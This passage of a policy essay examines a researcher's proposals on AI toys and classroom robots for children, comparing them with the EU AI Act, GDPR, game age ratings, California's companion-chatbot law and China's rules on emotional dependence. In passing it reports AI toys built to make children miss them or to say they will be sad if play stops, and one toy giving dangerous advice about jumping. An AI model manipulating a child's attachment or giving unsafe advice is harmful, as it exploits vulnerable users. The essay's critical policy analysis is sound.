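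One reply is that influence doesn't always invalidate consent. People who take advice from doctors and friends they like still make their own decisions. Boch's dissertation requires autonomous decisions to be free from covert influence, so an adult who knows that a company designed the robot to seem warm, and wants it anyway, could still consent. The argument is persuasive in the case of many adults, but it doesn't apply to a four-year-old, who can't make use of that knowledge.

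With young children, though, a parent usually decides whether to consent, often before anyone has used the toy or grown fond of it. Companies could keep the decision with parents by putting every consent request in the parent's app and never having the toy voice one. But the child's attachment to the toy can still influence the parent. If a mother wants to reject new data terms in March, she may have to take away a toy her son has slept beside since Christmas.

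Parents may also have no idea how companies store or reuse data once it leaves the home, even when the toy complies with American children's privacy law, as Brookings' *What happens when the toy talks back* points out. UNICEF's *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots* describes a review of companion apps, a related product, in which no app disclosed having carried out a data protection or child rights impact assessment.

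The best reply is that consent need not be the only protection. Boch and Thomas also propose time limits, restraint in displays of emotion and the rapid removal of harmful features, which protect a child whatever the parent has agreed to. For children, these measures are the stronger part of Boch's advice. A parent can sensibly let a company store a daughter's spelling mistakes and change that decision later, but it is much less clear that a parent can agree on her behalf to a toy designed to make her miss it.

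## AI in schools and the rules that protect children

Parents can decline to buy a talking toy, but pupils can rarely opt out of software chosen for them at school. The German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme observes in *AI and children* that even primary school children now encounter AI in learning apps, often long before they can judge it critically. They therefore depend on the law and their teachers' judgement for protection.

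Boch has written about schools only in passing. Her titles in IEAI's *Academic Publications* cover other subjects, such as robots, health apps and accountability for AI. Other people at TUM do the institute's research on education. Boch's contribution is a set of demands on regulators, most of which also concern adults.

### The institute's research on education

The main project, *Co-designing a Risk-Assessment Dashboard for AI Ethics Literacy in EdTech*, ran from 2022 to 2025 with IEAI funding, according to the Technical University of Munich. Urs Gasser, who works on technology policy, led it with Anna Keune, a learning scientist, and Matthias Grabmair, a legal technology specialist. Boch was not on the team. The researchers were concerned that people choosing educational technology (software and devices for teaching, learning or school administration) had little guidance on risks such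 as bias and loss of privacy, and that no legislation dealt specifically with the field.

They planned a framework for managing those risks, a design guide for AI ethics literacy, and a dashboard linking classroom scenarios to the software's functions and its ethical and legal risks. A head teacher considering an essay-marking program might, for example, look up a similar case and find a warning about pupils who write in a second language. The IEAI's project page includes ten scenarios for discussion, a research brief and a 2024 paper by Camila Hidalgo on agency in European education policy. It doesn't include a finished dashboard, so it is unclear whether such a tool would lead a school to buy better software.

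Gasser, Keune and colleagues (2025) summarise their findings in a poster with the same title. Debate about AI in education used to centre on learning, teaching, assessment and administration. Since the arrival of generative AI, which produces text and images on request, school policy has also addressed age limits and the right to have one's personal data erased (the "right to be forgotten"). Other new themes include cost, mental health and the role of human alternatives to AI. The researchers describe these policy themes but don't propose an age limit of their own.

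An age limit would be hard to apply in any case. *Generative AI and children*, by Molnar, Gasser and colleagues, points out that children encounter generative AI in search engines, messaging apps and educational software as well as in chatbots. If a school bars its younger pupils from ChatGPT, they may still read AI summaries when they search online for information about the Romans.

The project's other main finding, reported by Gasser and colleagues, is that young people gained a more nuanced understanding of AI ethics when they led the design work themselves, over several rounds, with both physical and digital materials. Keune and Santiago Hurtado describe an example in the IEAI's *Research Brief Q1 2025* (2025), in which young people made art with generative AI and craft materials. The researchers traced how this led the participants to formulate ethical principles. In a separate study,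 Keune, Hurtado and Simšič tried out AI scenarios at a summer camp and used video to see whether the participants' discussions reflected the OECD's principles for AI.

Boch had a similar aim when she used a video game to make people think about AI, though her participants played through someone else's story, while these young people made art. Video recordings can show what young people say about fairness while they work. The researchers would need a comparison group to find out whether making art teaches them more than an ordinary lesson.

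Keune returned to the subject at an IEAI panel in May 2026, where she argued that students learn best from projects that matter to them. According to *Experts from LMU, TUM, Technical University of Denmark and University of Copenhagen* (2026), the panel also discussed teachers' anxiety about AI. Christiane Lütge, who holds a chair in English teaching at LMU Munich, said teachers are "not fully in charge".

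Boch and colleagues want teachers to be trained so that robots "enhance rather than replace human instruction", but they don't describe what the training should contain. The experiments with autistic children suggest it could cover how a teacher can use a robot to start a conversation with a child instead of leaving the child alone with it. Researchers at the University of Luxembourg are more specific in a 2026 white paper for BEE SECURE, the country's internet-safety service. They reviewed the service's courses for teachers and parents and suggested updates on AI.

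### Age ratings and systems that write their own replies

Boch cites video-game age ratings as an example of regulation that grew out of public concern about children. The American games industry set up its rating board, the ESRB, in 1994 after Senate hearings on violent games. The European system, PEGI, followed in 2003. Both began as industry schemes, although some countries legally enforce PEGI's ratings in shops. Publishers declare what a game contains, and each game receives a minimum age and labels for content such as violence and bad language.

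This works because most of a game's content is fixed, so a reviewer who has seen the worst scenes can tell a parent what to expect. An AI toy makes up its replies, so no reviewer can see them all in advance. Miko 3's dangerous advice about where to jump from wasn't in a script that the manufacturer could have declared. The manufacturer can also change a toy's behaviour through a software update, which would leave the label on the box out of date.

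Games with online chat posed a smaller version of the problem. The ESRB dealt with it by warning parents that it did not rate what players said to each other, but such a warning is no use for a toy whose main feature is conversation.

A content rating for AI would have to include how often the product fails. Testers could hold several thousand conversations as a six-year-old would, report the share of dangerous replies and repeat the test after each update. Parents would still have to decide what rate they could tolerate. If one reply in a thousand were dangerous, a child who gets a hundred replies a day would receive a dangerous one every ten days on average.

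Ratings are better suited to design features, because a company chooses these in advance. It can declare whether a toy remembers conversations, sends messages when a child ignores it or asks a child not to leave. For games submitted from June 2026, PEGI also considers features that press players to come back, and it gives at least a 12 to any game that punishes them for staying away. A similar rule for toys would address attachment, which content ratings don't cover, and give age-appropriate design a concrete test. A school would need more than a rating, because a maths tutor can be suitable for nine-year-olds and still teach them very little.

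### Harm without a definition

Boch mainly criticizes existing rules for referring to psychological effects without defining psychological harm. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics urges governments to investigate the psychological and cognitive effects of AI on children and adolescents. The World Health Organization's 2024 guidance on AI in health warns against uses that cause preventable psychological harm. The EU's 2024 AI Act covers systems that manipulate people without their knowledge. Boch, citing a 2024 work by Leiser, argues that these texts are hard to turn into workable policy without a precise definition.

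The criticism matters most for the AI Act, which carries fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for the practices it bans. UNESCO's recommendation isn't binding, and UNESCO can reasonably leave the definitions to researchers when it asks for research. One of the Act's bans, in force since February 2025, covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It applies if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

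Suppose a toy tells a four-year-old that it will be sad if she stops playing. The toy exploits her age, and if she keeps playing, it has changed her behaviour. It is harder to decide whether the harm is significant. One late bedtime isn't significant harm, but a year of turning to the toy instead of her brother might be. The Act's preamble states that harm can accumulate over time, but it gives no measure of psychological harm, so Boch's criticism holds in the kind of case that worries her.

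In February 2025, a month before Boch submitted her dissertation, the European Commission partly filled this gap by publishing guidelines on the bans. They aren't binding, but their examples include a toy that rewards children for taking on increasingly risky challenges and a game that uses personalised rewards to encourage compulsive play. Brookings reports that the Act bans "voice-activated toys that encourage dangerous behaviour in children", but the ban itself doesn't mention toys. These toys are another example that EU institutions have used to explain the law.

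A precise definition of psychological harm would also have drawbacks. Legislators writing one in 2021 might well have listed anxiety and exposure to violence but left out attachment to a chatbot. Boch and colleagues themselves want policies to evolve with the technology, which is easier when the law uses broad terms. The AI Act partly meets this demand by requiring the Commission to review the lists of banned and high-risk uses every year. Evidence about which effects are serious would be more useful for those reviews than a fixed definition, and the measures that Boch's team plans to develop could help provide it.

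### The AI Act in the classroom

The AI Act's education rules mostly address a different risk from the ones that concern Boch. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they decide on admissions, evaluate what students have learned, assess what level of education someone should receive or detect cheating in tests. The makers of these systems must manage the risks, including any to people under 18, and allow for human oversight.

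In *AI Act its Relation to Children's Rights in Digital Environments*, the German children's charity DKHW counts children among those affected by AI when it assesses their performance or monitors their behaviour. A pupil may never talk to such a system. An unfair mark could harm a child more than an awkward conversation with a robot, but Boch's work on interactional technologies largely leaves out these uses of AI.

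The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. In May, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027, so a school buying marking software in late 2026 can't yet rely on them. Once the duties apply, they will probably cover some of the robots that Boch and colleagues recommend. A tutor that evaluates a pupil's progress and adapts its teaching to match counts as high-risk, but a chatbot that only explains fractions on request may not.

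EU law is stricter than Boch about AI that reads emotions. Since February 2025 it has banned AI that infers emotions from biometric data, such as faces or voices, in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. Boch and colleagues recommend robots that respond to users' emotions, and cite the study of iCat, a chess robot that judged pupils' moods partly by camera. Selling iCat to a European school today would probably break the law. The medical exception might allow a similar robot in therapy for autistic children.

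The ban covers schools but not homes, so a toy may still analyse a girl's tone of voice in her bedroom. A stricter rule for schools makes sense because pupils can't easily refuse what a school imposes. But if the concern is that young children are easy to influence, it applies just as much at home.

The Act partly meets Boch's demand for openness. Since August 2026, companies have had to tell people by the first interaction at the latest that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Boch and Thomas want a robot to repeat the message and to explain what it can't do. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, comes closer to this. When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

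Teacher training has weaker support. From February 2025, the AI Act required organisations using AI to do what they could to ensure their staff understood it well enough. In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing this duty with encouragement from governments and the Commission itself. Boch and colleagues want teachers to learn how to use a robot in a lesson, which neither version covers.

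### Children's data

Boch's papers leave open who should consent for a child. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, a parent must give or authorise consent for a child under 16 when an online service aimed directly at children relies on consent to process their data. Member states may lower the age to 13. The company must make reasonable efforts to check that the parent agreed, and must explain its use of data in language a child can understand.

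The GDPR also contains the right to be forgotten, one of the newer themes that Gasser and colleagues found in school policy. The regulation's preamble describes this right as especially relevant to people who consented as children, when they weren't fully aware of the risks. The right is weaker in schools, because state schools usually process data to carry out their public duties and don't need consent for it. They can refuse to delete records that those duties require. A school can therefore keep a pupil's chemistry marks even if she wants them erased, though she would have a better case for deleting her conversations with a homework chatbot.

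As written, these rules meet most of Boch's demands about data. She and Thomas also propose that users choose their privacy settings again every six months. The GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time but sets no such schedule, so a parent who has forgotten about the settings may never look at them again.

### China's rules on emotional dependence

None of the European rules directly addresses children becoming too attached to AI. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *The spread of AI companions and the challenges they generate* (May 2026) noted that very few countries had proposed legislation on AI companions. Brookings reports that a bipartisan group of US senators introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors.

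China has acted on dependence more directly. In April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other agencies issued interim measures for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally, which took effect on 15 July. Companies may not offer minors virtual relatives or partners, and they need a guardian's consent before offering other such services to children under 14. They must also send a reminder to anyone who has used a service for two hours without a break.

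These rules come closest to Boch and Thomas's recommendations on limiting use and protecting people from dependence. The ban on virtual relatives and partners is stricter than their advice, since they generally prefer safeguards to bans. The two-hour reminder is looser than they advise, because they want time limits that reflect a user's age and cognitive ability, and two hours is a very long time for a six-year-old to talk to a machine.

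Under the Chinese approach, detecting dependence also conflicts with protecting privacy. A December 2025 draft of the measures would have required companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene when they found signs of addiction. It did not define when fondness becomes dependence, so Boch's complaint about undefined harm applies here too. A robot in a European school that assessed pupils this way from their faces or voices could fall under the EU's ban on inferring emotions.
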